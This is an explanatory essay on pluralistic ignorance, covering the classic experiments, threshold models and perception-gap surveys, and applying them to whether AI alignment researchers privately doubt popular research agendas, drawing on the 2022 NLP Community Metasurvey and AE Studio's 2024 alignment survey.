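# Pluralistic ignorance and unvoiced doubts about popular alignment research agendas

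## What pluralistic ignorance is and how it could arise among alignment researchers

Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which many members of a group privately doubt something, do not say so, and underestimate how many others share the doubt. The social psychologist Floyd Allport described it in 1924 as an "illusion of universality of opinions", and he and his student Daniel Katz gave it its current name in a 1931 book. Miller points out in *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research, that people in this state have a definite but wrong idea of what their group thinks, although the name suggests they have no idea. Katz found an early case among White fraternity members. Most of them told him privately that they had no objection to admitting students from racial minorities, but they kept voting to exclude those students because they thought most other members objected.

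AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Much of the work falls into research agendas, which are lines of research that many people pursue with a shared account of how the work would make AI safe. Some people suspect that some popular agendas are like the fraternity rule, in that many researchers doubt them but assume their colleagues believe in them. If so, money and careers are going into work that many of the people doing it no longer believe in, and an honest count of the doubters might quickly redirect both. If not, a critic who thinks most colleagues silently agree is in fact in the minority, and still has to persuade them that the agenda is flawed.

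The suspicion of pluralistic ignorance is correct for a given agenda if doubts about it are common, researchers keep those doubts to themselves, and colleagues underestimate how common they are. If the doubts are rare, a sceptic who feels alone is right. If researchers voice them, the field has an open controversy, though people may still misjudge how many are on each side. Psychologists often define pluralistic ignorance more broadly, as any shared misjudgement of a group's views, whether or not people stay silent. The test here includes silence because the charge against alignment research concerns unvoiced doubts.

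### States that look the same from outside

Pluralistic ignorance overlaps considerably with what the economist Timur Kuran calls "preference falsification". Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition, "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". A person falsifies a preference under social pressure, whereas pluralistic ignorance is a condition of a group's beliefs about itself, and either can occur without the other. A researcher who praises an agenda in a grant application, knowing that most colleagues find it weak, falsifies a preference but isn't mistaken about what anyone else thinks. A whole department can also misjudge its own views without anyone saying anything insincere, if the doubters keep quiet.

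Honest deference is harder to distinguish from pluralistic ignorance. A researcher who doubts an agenda may reasonably give those doubts less weight after noticing that people who know it better seem confident. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, use an older distinction from social psychology to separate the two. In herd behaviour, people copy others because they think the others know more, whereas in pluralistic ignorance they go along because they want approval and believe the others are the majority. Herd behaviour can also go badly wrong if the people being copied were guessing. Learning how many colleagues share the doubts would give a deferring researcher evidence about the agenda, while a researcher who kept quiet out of fear would take it as permission to speak.

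In an open secret, everyone knows that the doubts are widespread but nobody voices them, perhaps because a funder or an employer would mind. This differs from pluralistic ignorance because people don't underestimate how common the doubts are, so a survey would tell them little they hadn't already worked out. It might still help by creating common knowledge, which is stronger than just knowing that others have doubts: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Someone who doesn't want to speak up alone may need common knowledge before speaking.

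Pluralistic ignorance regularly appears in the same data as the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's own view. The two seem like opposites, since the false consensus effect would lead a doubter to imagine too many fellow doubters, but they are arithmetically compatible.

### The perception gap

Researchers usually measure pluralistic ignorance with two questions. One asks respondents what they believe, and the other, a prediction question, asks what their colleagues believe. Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance*, a guide to surveys its students run, describes the comparison: average the individual attitudes, average the estimates of the group's attitude, and see whether the two differ significantly. The sample has to represent the group, or the first average is itself wrong. For a statement that people either endorse or do not, the comparison gives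 a single number:

perception gap = mean predicted share who agree − actual share who agree

If 30% of researchers agree with the statement that an agenda is promising, and researchers on average predict that 60% of their colleagues agree, the gap is +30 percentage points. A negative gap on the same statement would mean that the agenda has more support than researchers think, the opposite of the suspected pattern.

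If the 30% of respondents who endorse the statement predict, on average, that 74% of colleagues endorse it, and the 70% who do not endorse it predict 54%, the overall mean is 0.3 × 74 + 0.7 × 54 = 60, so the gap is still +30. But endorsers' estimate is 20 points higher than non-endorsers', which is a false consensus effect. Miller distinguishes the two statistically. False consensus is a correlation between one's own view and one's estimate of others, while pluralistic ignorance is a difference between two means, so a data set can have both. In this example, non-endorsers' tendency to see their own view in others was too weak to stop them from underestimating their share of the field, which they put at 46% when it is 70%.

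People who have no idea tend to guess near the middle, and if every respondent had answered 50%, the gap would have been +20 without any social pressure. Such guesses make rare opinions look more common and common ones look rarer. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, cite this pattern in international data on affirmative action, where people underestimate approval if a majority approves and overestimate it if a minority does. They interpret the pattern as a sign that a society is near a tipping point, but uncertainty alone would produce much the same result. A gap on one statement is therefore weak evidence. A gap is better evidence if it puts the average guess on the wrong side of 50%, or if it appears for some agendas but not for others that are equally unpopular.

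A gap also does not show whether people have been voicing their views, and a respondent who does not call an agenda promising may have no opinion of it. Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance* cites a 2021 review by Sargent and Newman, which cautions that most of the evidence on pluralistic ignorance comes from surveys taken at a single moment and that such surveys cannot rule out that people adjust their answers to look good to the researcher.

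### What the experiments found

The best-known illustration of pluralistic ignorance is a lecture in which the professor pauses for questions and no student raises a hand, though all of them are lost. Miller and McFarland (2024), in *When Social Comparison Goes Awry*, a reissued 1991 chapter, observe that the silence is easy to understand, since nobody wants to look foolish. The odd part is that each student takes the others' silence as a sign that they understood.

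In 1987, Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland studied pluralistic ignorance by giving students a confusing text and leaving them free to ask the experimenter about it. Students who didn't ask said that fear of embarrassment had stopped them, but they thought the others who hadn't asked were not confused. The students knew what their peers had done but misread the reason for it, which rules out the most obvious explanation of pluralistic ignorance, that people see too little of one another.

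Miller's review gives two reasons why people who know that their own composure is an act still take everyone else's at face value. The first is that people overestimate how much of their inner state shows, so a confused student believes they look more confused than the calm students around them. The second is that people feel their own embarrassment but rarely see other people's, so they come to think that they are unusually prone to it. In both cases, the doubter concludes that they really do differ from the group.

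In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Miller studied pluralistic ignorance about an established norm, drinking at Princeton. They asked students from all four years how comfortable they were with the way people drank on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. Students rated themselves less comfortable than both the average student and their own friends. They also thought opinion was more uniform than it was. Over time the men's private attitudes moved towards the norm they had wrongly attributed to everybody else, though the women's did not, so a mistaken belief about a group can become partly true as members adjust to it. An earlier survey by Perkins and Berkowitz shows how large such errors can be. According to Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, almost two thirds of its respondents chose a moderate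 statement as their own view of drinking, and fewer than 20% chose either of the two most permissive ones. Over 60% picked one of those two as the general attitude on campus.

Schroeder and Prentice then tried to correct the mistake. They assigned 452 new students, in their first weeks at Princeton, to discuss either how to make responsible decisions when drinking or data showing how students misjudge one another. Four to six months later, in a subsample, the students who had discussed the misjudgement reported drinking significantly less than the others. Drinking was self-reported, and every student took part in a discussion because university officials thought it wrong to leave anyone out. Discussing the misjudgement seems to have worked more by weakening the norm's influence, especially on students who were most sensitive to social pressure, than by lowering students' estimates of how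 much drinking their peers approved of. If the same holds in a research field, people can become freer to dissent once they know that opinion is divided, even if they have only a vague idea of the proportions.

In all these cases, people merely went along with others. Willer and colleagues tested whether people would also punish someone who did not. They had 52 students taste three cups of non-alcoholic wine. The first two came from the same bottle, and the third was the same wine with vinegar added. Before rating the cups, each student saw the ratings of four other tasters, whom the computer had invented. All four praised the first cup and, on average, rated the identical second cup lower than the one with vinegar. A fifth invented taster, who rated after the student, gave the two identical cups the same grade. Of the 51 students with usable data, 27 rated the second cup below the first,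 13 rated them equal and 11 preferred the second.

The tasters then graded one another's ability, half of them in public and half anonymously. Students who had gone along with the group graded the lone dissenter below the conformists in public, but above them when grading anonymously. The effect is statistically modest (p < .03) and comes from strangers at computer terminals. In a pilot with 18 people, participants ignored the invented tasters' praise for the vinegar. Willer and colleagues suspect that people join and enforce a false consensus only where they are somewhat uncertain themselves. Most questions about how to make future AI systems safe leave room for that kind of uncertainty.

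In another study, closer to academic life, researchers gave 76 students a passage from the physicist Alan Sokal's deliberately meaningless parody of scholarly theory, attributed to an invented Harvard philosopher with a "genius" grant. Sixteen students graded it privately, giving it an average of 1.56 on a scale where an A is worth 4. The other 60 graded it after seeing four invented readers praise it, and gave it an average of 2.73. That difference alone does not prove insincerity, since the students may have sincerely deferred to the favourable opinions. The grades that the students gave one another are better evidence. Those who had praised the text rated its one critic about as highly as its other admirers when grading in private, but gave the critic lower grades in public.

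This kind of enforcement convinces onlookers that the enforcer is sincere. In a final study, 45 students read about a person who had praised the nonsense text, then guessed how that person had rated it in a confidential questionnaire. They guessed 7.73 out of 10 if the person had also rated a critic of the text as less competent, and 6.31 if the person had rated the critic and a fellow admirer equally. Harsh treatment of a critic therefore makes a research agenda look more sincerely supported, whether or not it is. Willer and colleagues also argue that a norm people enforce on each other can survive after they learn what others really think, whereas a norm that rests on misperception alone collapses.

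### Thresholds, and the price of speaking

Kuran built a theory of revolutions on the same idea. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he argued that people who come to dislike their government hide this while the opposition looks weak, so a regime that seems unshakeable can lose its support after a slight, accidental rise in the opposition's apparent size. He and others soon applied the argument to the collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments. The mechanism comes from threshold models, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced in 1978. In these models, each person acts once enough others have acted, and the number required varies from person to person.

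For example, ten researchers might all doubt an agenda, and each will say so publicly once they believe that a certain number of the others share the doubt. Their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and at first they can judge what the others think only from public statements. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks, so the other nine can now see one doubter. Each of them needs at least two, so nobody else speaks. An observer would conclude that there is one eccentric critic and that the other nine are content with the agenda.

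Now suppose someone publishes a survey showing that all ten have doubts. Each learns that nine others share their doubt, and since no threshold is higher than nine, all ten speak. Even a less convincing survey could have this effect. If it persuaded readers only that two colleagues shared their doubt, both people with threshold 2 would speak. With the first speaker, that makes three public doubters, which is enough for the person who needs three, and so on until all ten have spoken. The same thing would happen without a survey if a single threshold fell from 2 to 1, because the first speaker would prompt a second, those two would prompt a third, and so on. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, draws the general lesson that very small differences in the distribution of thresholds can make the difference between unanimity on one side and unanimity on the other. The amount of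 open criticism in a field is therefore weak evidence of how much doubt there is.

The survey works in the example because the thresholds count people who doubt. If they counted people who have spoken, the same survey would change nothing at first, because there would still be only one speaker. That version describes researchers who stay silent because they fear exposure, rather than because they misjudge their colleagues' views, and there is evidence that real people often behave this way. Miller's review describes the results of correcting misperceptions as uncertain. People have to accept that they misread what they saw, and they usually adjust their estimates only part of the way towards the true figure. Even then they may not speak, because learning that most colleagues agree does not stop the few who disagree from objecting loudly. In one experiment on HIV risk, after researchers corrected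 students' beliefs about their peers' behaviour, women reported fewer partners and men reported more condom use, but neither group reported more conversations with partners about safe sex.

Revealing private opinion has also sometimes worked. Supporters of Prohibition in the United States tried to stop straw polls on it, and two psychologists of the time wrote that when polls did appear, Prohibition "collapsed like a punctured balloon". Miller suggests that the outcome depends on what people fear. Many voters had held back out of respect for what they took to be the majority's will, and a poll removes that reason completely.

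Gavrilets and colleagues put both obstacles, the mistaken belief and the cost of speaking, into one model. Each person can publicly support a new norm (x = 1), support the old one (x = −1) or stay silent (x = 0). Each has a private attitude y and a belief ỹ about the average attitude of others, both between −1 and 1, where positive numbers favour the new norm. The payoff of an action is

u = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂ỹx

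Here b is the benefit of the new norm and c is the cost of taking any public position. The weight k₁ is how much people mind acting against their own attitude, and k₂ is how much they mind going against the attitude they attribute to others. Silence has a payoff of zero, so a person speaks up for the new norm only if b + k₁y + k₂ỹ exceeds c.

Suppose the new norm is doubt about an agenda, b is 0, and both weights are 1. A researcher has real doubts (y = 0.5) but thinks that colleagues lean the other way (ỹ = −0.3), so the sum is 0.2. If speaking costs 0.4, the researcher stays silent. If a survey then reveals that colleagues are just as doubtful, ỹ rises to 0.5 and the sum to 1.0, and the researcher speaks. But if speaking costs 1.2, the researcher stays silent even after the survey, and only a lower cost would change that.

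In the full model, attitudes and beliefs also change over time, at speeds that depend on how strictly a culture enforces its norms. Where norms are loose, Gavrilets and colleagues expect change to come mainly from accurate information, such as published polls and a clear case for the benefits of the new norm. In tight cultures, they recommend using anonymity or legal protection to make speaking up less risky, after which a visible minority can set off a cascade. They also found that a gap between what people believe and what they think others believe can open even when nobody lies or keeps silent, because people change their own minds faster than they update their picture of everyone else's views. This gap rises to a peak and then shrinks, so two surveys of the same group at different times could give opposite answers.

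This work is theoretical and has no data behind it. Its formulas linking a culture's tightness to its psychology were chosen for plausibility and simplicity. Biased sampling, the error people make when the colleagues they hear from differ from those they don't, was deliberately left out. That omission may be serious in alignment research.

### The alignment field

The field is small. Counts from around 2025 put the number of people working full-time on AI safety at about a thousand, and it has grown since. Many of its researchers work at companies that build frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A few large funders pay for much of the work outside these companies. The biggest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another is the Survival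 and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Many people came to the field through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good, and in which colleagues, friends and grantmakers are often the same people.

Alignment researchers publish at machine-learning conferences, but much of the argument over agendas takes place on three websites. LessWrong began in 2009 as a forum about human rationality and became the field's main place for public discussion. The Alignment Forum is a more technical offshoot that limits who can post, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. The EA Forum deals more with priorities, funding and the effective altruism movement itself. Readers on all three vote posts and comments up or down, and pseudonyms are common.

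Four kinds of work come up most often in these arguments. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. For some years, one of their favourite tools was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits a network's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each can be understood. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what reliable goal-directed agents would be. It is the speciality of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley.

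Hidden doubt could build up among alignment researchers because the people who write most about an agenda are the people working on it, and someone who has quietly given up on it usually writes about something else. Miller reviews several groups that misjudged their own views because the members they heard from were unusual. Prison guards with hardline views tended to appoint themselves spokesmen for the rest, and students at Vassar College overestimated how liberal their peers were because the most liberal students and teachers were the most vocal. A newcomer who learns what alignment researchers think from the top posts on a forum is relying on a similarly skewed sample.

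Politeness could add to the error. A researcher who wants to express a doubt without insulting a colleague will hedge it, and people overestimate how clearly a hedged message comes across. Managers, for instance, overestimate how clear their negative feedback is, but not how clear their praise is. So a reviewer may believe they have told a colleague that an agenda is hopeless, while the colleague heard some useful suggestions. Researchers also have ordinary reasons for discretion, including fear of funders and loyalty to an employer, so all the conditions of the threshold example are present.

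The closest precedent among professionals comes from company boards. According to Simply Psychology, Westphal and Bednar found in 2005 that directors of struggling firms privately doubted the firm's strategy but assumed their fellow directors were confident in it. They also found that the firms kept failing strategies longer than the directors individually thought wise. Directors are experienced and have good reason to want the right answer, so intelligence and good intentions evidently don't prevent pluralistic ignorance.

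However, alignment researchers argue constantly and in public, which counts against pluralistic ignorance. People can gain status on the forums by picking apart popular ideas, and they can easily post under a pseudonym. The field is also small enough that a person can hear the views of a sizeable fraction of it at a few conferences. In the terms Gavrilets and colleagues use, the forums look like a loose culture, where misperceptions are sharp but do not last. The safety teams of AI companies may well be tighter cultures. Miller also notes that people in the aggregate are usually very good at estimating what their peers believe, with pluralistic ignorance as the striking exception. A fair starting guess about any group is therefore that its members know each other's views fairly well, and surveys since 2024 have tested that guess for alignment researchers.

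People tend to think they are better than average at things they value, which psychologists call the false uniqueness effect. In a community that prizes independent thought, researchers may therefore overestimate how independent their own thinking is compared with their colleagues'. A researcher who reports that everyone else has accepted an agenda uncritically may have found a case of pluralistic ignorance, or may just enjoy being the one who sees its flaws, while their colleagues each see themselves the same way.

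## The 2022 survey that asked language-processing researchers to predict their colleagues' views

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that gets machines to handle human language, and large language models grew out of it. NLP researchers were asked to predict their colleagues' views before alignment researchers were. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in May and June 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They presented 32 contested statements about the field, such as that it "focuses too much on scaling up machine learning models", and asked respondents whether they agreed and how many of their colleagues would.

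Michael and colleagues use "sociological beliefs" for beliefs about what other people in a field think. Such a belief is false if researchers' predictions of their colleagues' answers don't match the actual answers. They took the idea from the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who surveyed their own profession in 2009 and suspected that a field's received wisdom rests on "what most people think most people think". A false sociological belief can do harm even if nobody is afraid to speak. A junior researcher may drop a topic they consider important because they expect reviewers to dismiss it, and an author may spend pages defending a claim they think is provocative but most readers already accept.

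### Who answered, and how they predicted

Michael and colleagues aimed the survey at people who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years in the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional body. They counted 6,323 people who qualified. They advertised the survey on Twitter, through the ACL's mailing list and with flyers and stickers at its conference in Dublin, and promised to donate $10 to charity for each response. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 met the publication requirement, about 5% of the target group. All the published results come from those 327.

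Of the respondents, 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members, and only 8% lived in Asia or the Pacific, compared with 26% of members. Almost three quarters worked in academia. In the conference version of the paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) say they did not weight the answers to correct for these imbalances because they had no reliable figures on the make-up of the target group, and because giving extra weight to a handful of Asian respondents would mostly have magnified noise.

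Respondents chose between "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" and "disagree", with no neutral option. Those who leaned only slightly to one side were told to choose a "weakly" answer, so an agreement figure of 72% includes many people without strong feelings. The percentages exclude respondents who declined to take a side, who made up less than a fifth of the total on every statement.

After each set of statements, respondents predicted what share of the target group would agree, strongly or weakly, by choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. To calculate the average prediction, Michael and colleagues counted each band as its midpoint, so 20–40% became 30%.

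### The gaps

The table shows the results for nine statements, with the perception gap (the average prediction minus the actual share) in the last column.

| Statement, shortened | Actually agreed | Average prediction | Perception gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% | +30 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% | −14 |
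| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% | −23 |
| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 50% | 38% | −12 |
| Some important problems will require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts | 51% | 37% | −14 |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% | −29 |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% | −19 |
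| Most research on building explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% | −14 |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% | −2 |

Respondents thought faith in scale was nearly three times as common as it actually was, the largest error in the survey. The error about interdisciplinary work was almost as large. Although 82% of respondents wanted more of it, only 11% expected that more than 80% of their colleagues would.

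These two gaps are weaker evidence than they look. If every respondent had picked the middle band, the gaps would have been +33 for scaling and −32 for interdisciplinary work, slightly larger than the real ones. Also, for a statement with 17% support, the right answer counts as 10%, the lowest value available, so every wrong answer raises the average. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results may just reflect unsure respondents guessing closer to 50%.

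Some of the smaller gaps are harder to attribute to uncertainty. On linguistic structure, the middle band was the correct answer, but respondents' average prediction was well below it. Expert-designed assumptions and the idea that a text-only model could understand language each had 51% support, yet respondents predicted 37% for the first and 49% for the second. Uncertainty alone would have produced similar predictions for both. Respondents seem to have shared a definite but mistaken belief that their colleagues had given up on building expert knowledge into language systems.

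Research on explaining what models do was the survey topic closest to an alignment agenda. Half the respondents thought that most work on building explainable models was on the wrong track, 14 points more than the average prediction. For work on interpreting "black-box" models, which is closer to mechanistic interpretability, 42% thought so, compared with an average prediction of 35%.

Michael and colleagues found that the most confident respondents made the least accurate predictions. Those who called themselves "completely confident" were off by an average of 20.9 percentage points, while the "slightly confident", who did best, were off by 18.5. The difference is small and only about 5% of respondents were completely confident, but it is a reason to be wary of anyone who claims to know what a field privately thinks.

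### How a field can misjudge itself without anyone hiding a view

Michael and colleagues picked their statements partly because researchers were already arguing about them in public, so doubts about scale were no secret in 2022. Participants in another study of the field, *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), also brought up scaling, benchmarks and the influence of industry, and their views agreed with the Metasurvey where the two overlapped. The Metasurvey supports two of the conditions for pluralistic ignorance, that the doubts were common and that colleagues underestimated them, but it has no data on whether respondents had kept quiet. On scale, at least, the field looks more like one where researchers disagreed openly but misjudged how many colleagues held each view.

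A vocal minority is enough to produce that overestimate, even if nobody hides or misstates an opinion. Among the respondents, 18% posted regularly about NLP on Twitter, and another 58% followed the discussion there but rarely joined in. If the 17% who believed in scale each wrote about it a little over four times as often as everyone else, they would have written 47% of the posts on the subject. A colleague who took those posts as a fair sample would then have made the same prediction as the average respondent.

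Money can also make a view look more popular than it is. Only a few companies could afford to train the largest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and those models attracted a lot of attention. A researcher who expected scaling to stall might have kept publishing about syntax, and few readers would have taken that as a sign of doubt about scaling. Over four fifths of respondents expected companies to produce the most-cited papers of the next decade, and about three quarters thought companies had too much influence on the field.

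The views people heard may have been unrepresentative in other ways too. Women were much more likely than men to think that linguistic structure would be necessary (65% against 42%), and the average prediction of 38% was much closer to the men's answer. Respondents may also have pictured a field with a larger share of industry researchers than the survey had, which would explain part of the gap. That can't fully explain the result on interdisciplinary work, because 68% of industry respondents wanted more of it, well above the predicted 53%.

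Two thirds of respondents agreed that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value, but the average prediction was just under half. Silence is a more plausible explanation here, because a researcher presumably risks more by calling most of their colleagues' work dubious than by complaining about the size of models. Michael and colleagues suggest that people who hold this view may be less likely to voice it in public, but also that colleagues may hear the critics and wrongly dismiss them as unrepresentative. The data can't separate the two explanations.

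### What became of the doubts about scale

Opinion in AI moved quickly after the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, compares two surveys that asked AI researchers when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, roughly machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

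By late 2026, language models could hold a conversation, translate, summarise and often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some of the 83% who rejected the statement on scaling can still defend their answer. The statement was that "established existing techniques" would be enough for "any" important problem, and today's models also depend on methods that were new or immature in 2022, such as reinforcement learning that trains a model to reason at length before it answers. Respondents could also reject so strong a claim and still expect a great deal from larger models, and 57% thought recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence.

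But anyone who rejected the statement because they expected large general-purpose models to stall was wrong. The belief that linguistic structure would be necessary has also held up poorly, because models without any hand-built grammar can now largely handle translation, summarisation and question answering. A single important problem that needs such structure would still prove the belief right. So a doubt about the direction of a field can be widely shared, underestimated and mistaken. An accurate count in 2022 would have encouraged the sceptics shortly before the evidence turned against them. Similarly, evidence that most alignment researchers privately doubt an agenda would be a reason to re-examine it, but the agenda might still be sound.

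One could object that an opinion that turns out to be more popular than people expected is especially likely to be right. Michael and colleagues discuss a rule that Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed in 2017 based on this idea. If you ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many will wrongly say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that this mistake is common, so they predict that plenty of others will say yes. "No" then gets more votes than people predicted, and the rule picks it even if most people say yes.

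The rule favours the sceptics when applied to the Metasurvey. On scaling, 83% of respondents rejected the statement, compared with a predicted 53%, and linguistic structure also had more support than expected. Michael and colleagues warned against reading such results as the truth and noted that the rule has a mixed record on future events. It works best where an informed minority knows the answer and knows that others don't. In 2022 nobody knew how far scaling would go, and researchers are in much the same position now about whether a given alignment agenda will work on future systems.

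### Later surveys with prediction questions

No one appears to have repeated the Metasurvey among AI researchers in 2025 or 2026. Two surveys published in 2025 included prediction questions, but these were about whether AI systems might develop subjective experience, not about research agendas.

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey, run in May 2024, used two versions of the main question. In one, researchers gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by a certain date. Their median for 2034 was 25%, but on average they predicted that their colleagues' median would be about 44%. In the other, researchers named the year by which the probability would reach a certain level, and they predicted their colleagues' answers accurately. Because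 the misjudgement appeared in only one version, it is a poor basis for conclusions about what researchers think their colleagues believe.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, found an error in the opposite direction. In February and March 2025 they asked 67 experts how likely it was that computer systems capable of subjective experience would exist by 2040, and what the median answer in their own area of expertise would be. The 18 experts on AI research and policy predicted 32% on average, but the actual median was 50%. A tendency to guess close to 50% can't explain this error, since 50% was the right answer. Caviola and Saad suggest that social or professional pressure may stop people from saying they expect such systems soon, which would fit pluralistic ignorance. They also suggest that the survey may have attracted people who expected such systems unusually soon,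 and that respondents didn't allow for this.

The other groups' predictions suggest a simpler explanation, that most people guessed about 30% whatever their own group believed. Philosophers and other academics predicted 33% for their own group (the actual median was 35%), professional forecasters predicted 30% (actual 15%), and people with no specific expertise predicted 32% (actual 31.5%). Only the specialists in digital minds predicted something noticeably different, at 42% (actual 50.5%). The last three groups had between four and 18 members, so their figures are rough. The philosophers may have looked well informed only because their group's median happened to be close to 30%.

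## What alignment researchers believe and what they think their peers believe: surveys from 2024 to 2026

In early 2024, AE Studio, a software consultancy that pays for alignment research out of its profits, ran the best-known survey of what alignment researchers think their peers believe. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, published that May, covers about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 people who were active in effective altruism but did no technical alignment work. Three AE Studio staff, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), republished the alignment half separately as *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*.

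After a long set of personality and values questions, respondents rated statements about the field on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They rated each statement twice, first for their own opinion ("I think X") and later for what they thought their peers believed ("I think the community believes X").

### Who answered

AE Studio advertised the survey on the forums as a short anonymous form and promised to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each alignment researcher who completed it. Respondents who named their employer came from about two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research, but not Google DeepMind. About 80% had funding for their work, and 18% led or helped lead an organisation. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more.

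Readers disputed whether the sample was representative. One researcher who quit partway through said the form was long and full of compulsory questions that didn't interest them. They expected few busy senior people to finish a survey from a for-profit company they barely knew. AE Studio had said the survey would take 10 to 15 minutes, but another respondent timed it at 30. AE Studio replied that respondents' employers and the share of funded researchers were better evidence about the sample than one person's expectations. But the list of employers doesn't show whether the sample was representative, since a single respondent was enough to put a company on it.

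The donations may also have attracted an unusual group of respondents. One wrote in the comments on the EA Forum copy of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* that they had heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money at the time. They filled it in largely to earn the camp $40, and weren't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. The camp received 37 of the 93 donations, more than any other organisation. AE Studio pointed out that only seven of 124 respondents said they were involved with the camp, and that its public appeal for funds could explain its popularity.

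The same commenter found in the public data that about 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who had not. So the result on at least one important question depends heavily on how many newcomers the sample contains. AE Studio said its main findings held up when it filtered the sample in various ways, and it released the anonymised answers and its code in a repository called *alignment survey dashboard* so that others could check.

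### An accurate ranking of agendas

AE Studio grouped research agendas into broad categories taken from a catalogue of the field, the *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*. Respondents rated how promising each category was and predicted how their peers would rate it. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave. They gave the next highest ratings to attempts to control models more directly, for example by removing deception or editing what a model has learned. They gave lower ratings to getting AI systems to solve alignment themselves, and the lowest to theoretical work.

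Respondents predicted this order accurately. This is the most direct evidence available on whether alignment researchers overestimate support for the popular agendas, and it suggests that they don't. A representative of MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, reported a similar order among its summer 2024 applicants and prospective mentors, with interpretability and evaluations ahead of scalable oversight, and agent foundations and other theory last. This is only a rough check, because applicants may be choosing topics they can get a place to work on.

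Researchers can correctly rank agendas by their peers' support and still misjudge how much support each one has. Suppose they rated interpretability 1.0 on average and theory 0.2, on a scale from −2 to +2, but predicted averages of 1.5 and 0.7. They would have the order right but overestimate support for both. AE Studio praises its respondents' accuracy about the "relative promise" of agendas, which is mainly a claim about the order.

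Respondents could also have predicted the community's average rating accurately without knowing anything about their colleagues. If everyone simply gave their own rating as their prediction, the average prediction would equal the average opinion. Someone who privately thought interpretability was hopeless would then be badly wrong about their peers, but the error wouldn't show in the average. Comparing each person's own rating with their prediction would show whether this happened. Respondents can't have done this throughout the survey, because their predictions on several other statements were well off.

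The categories are also broad. A researcher can be enthusiastic about interpretability and still think that a particular tool, such as the sparse autoencoder, is a dead end. So someone could know how much researchers like interpretability in general and still be wrong about what they think of the work that most interpretability researchers are doing.

### Where respondents misjudged their peers

Respondents were less accurate about their peers' views on several questions that had little to do with the merits of particular agendas. In the table, "capabilities" means how much AI systems can do, as opposed to how safe they are. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks.

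| Statement, shortened | Respondents' own view | What they expected of their peers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research that might also advance capabilities should not be done | About 70% disagreed | Mostly agreement |
| Advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals | About 65% disagreed | Mostly agreement |
| There will be AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | Most peers expect it |
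| Alignment should be a more multidisciplinary field | Over 55% agreed | A lukewarm response |
| The field will make significant progress on alignment before AGI | Hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Not particularly hopeful |

The percentages on capabilities come from *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a follow-up that AE Studio published in September 2024. It describes the error more cautiously than the original write-up, saying only that respondents expected their peers to be much more hostile to capabilities work than those peers were. AE Studio attributes the respondents' own view to a belief that capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment research could hardly speed them up. That would also explain how most of the same people could support a pause or a dramatic slowdown.

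This result looks more like pluralistic ignorance than any other in the survey. The tolerant view was common, respondents underestimated how common it was, and those who held it had an obvious reason to keep quiet. In a community that worries about the pace of AI, someone who says it is fine for safety research to make models more capable might sound careless or like an apologist for the AI companies. But AE Studio did not ask respondents whether they had ever told anyone their view, so their silence is a guess. Two respondents also complained that the questions about capabilities were unclear.

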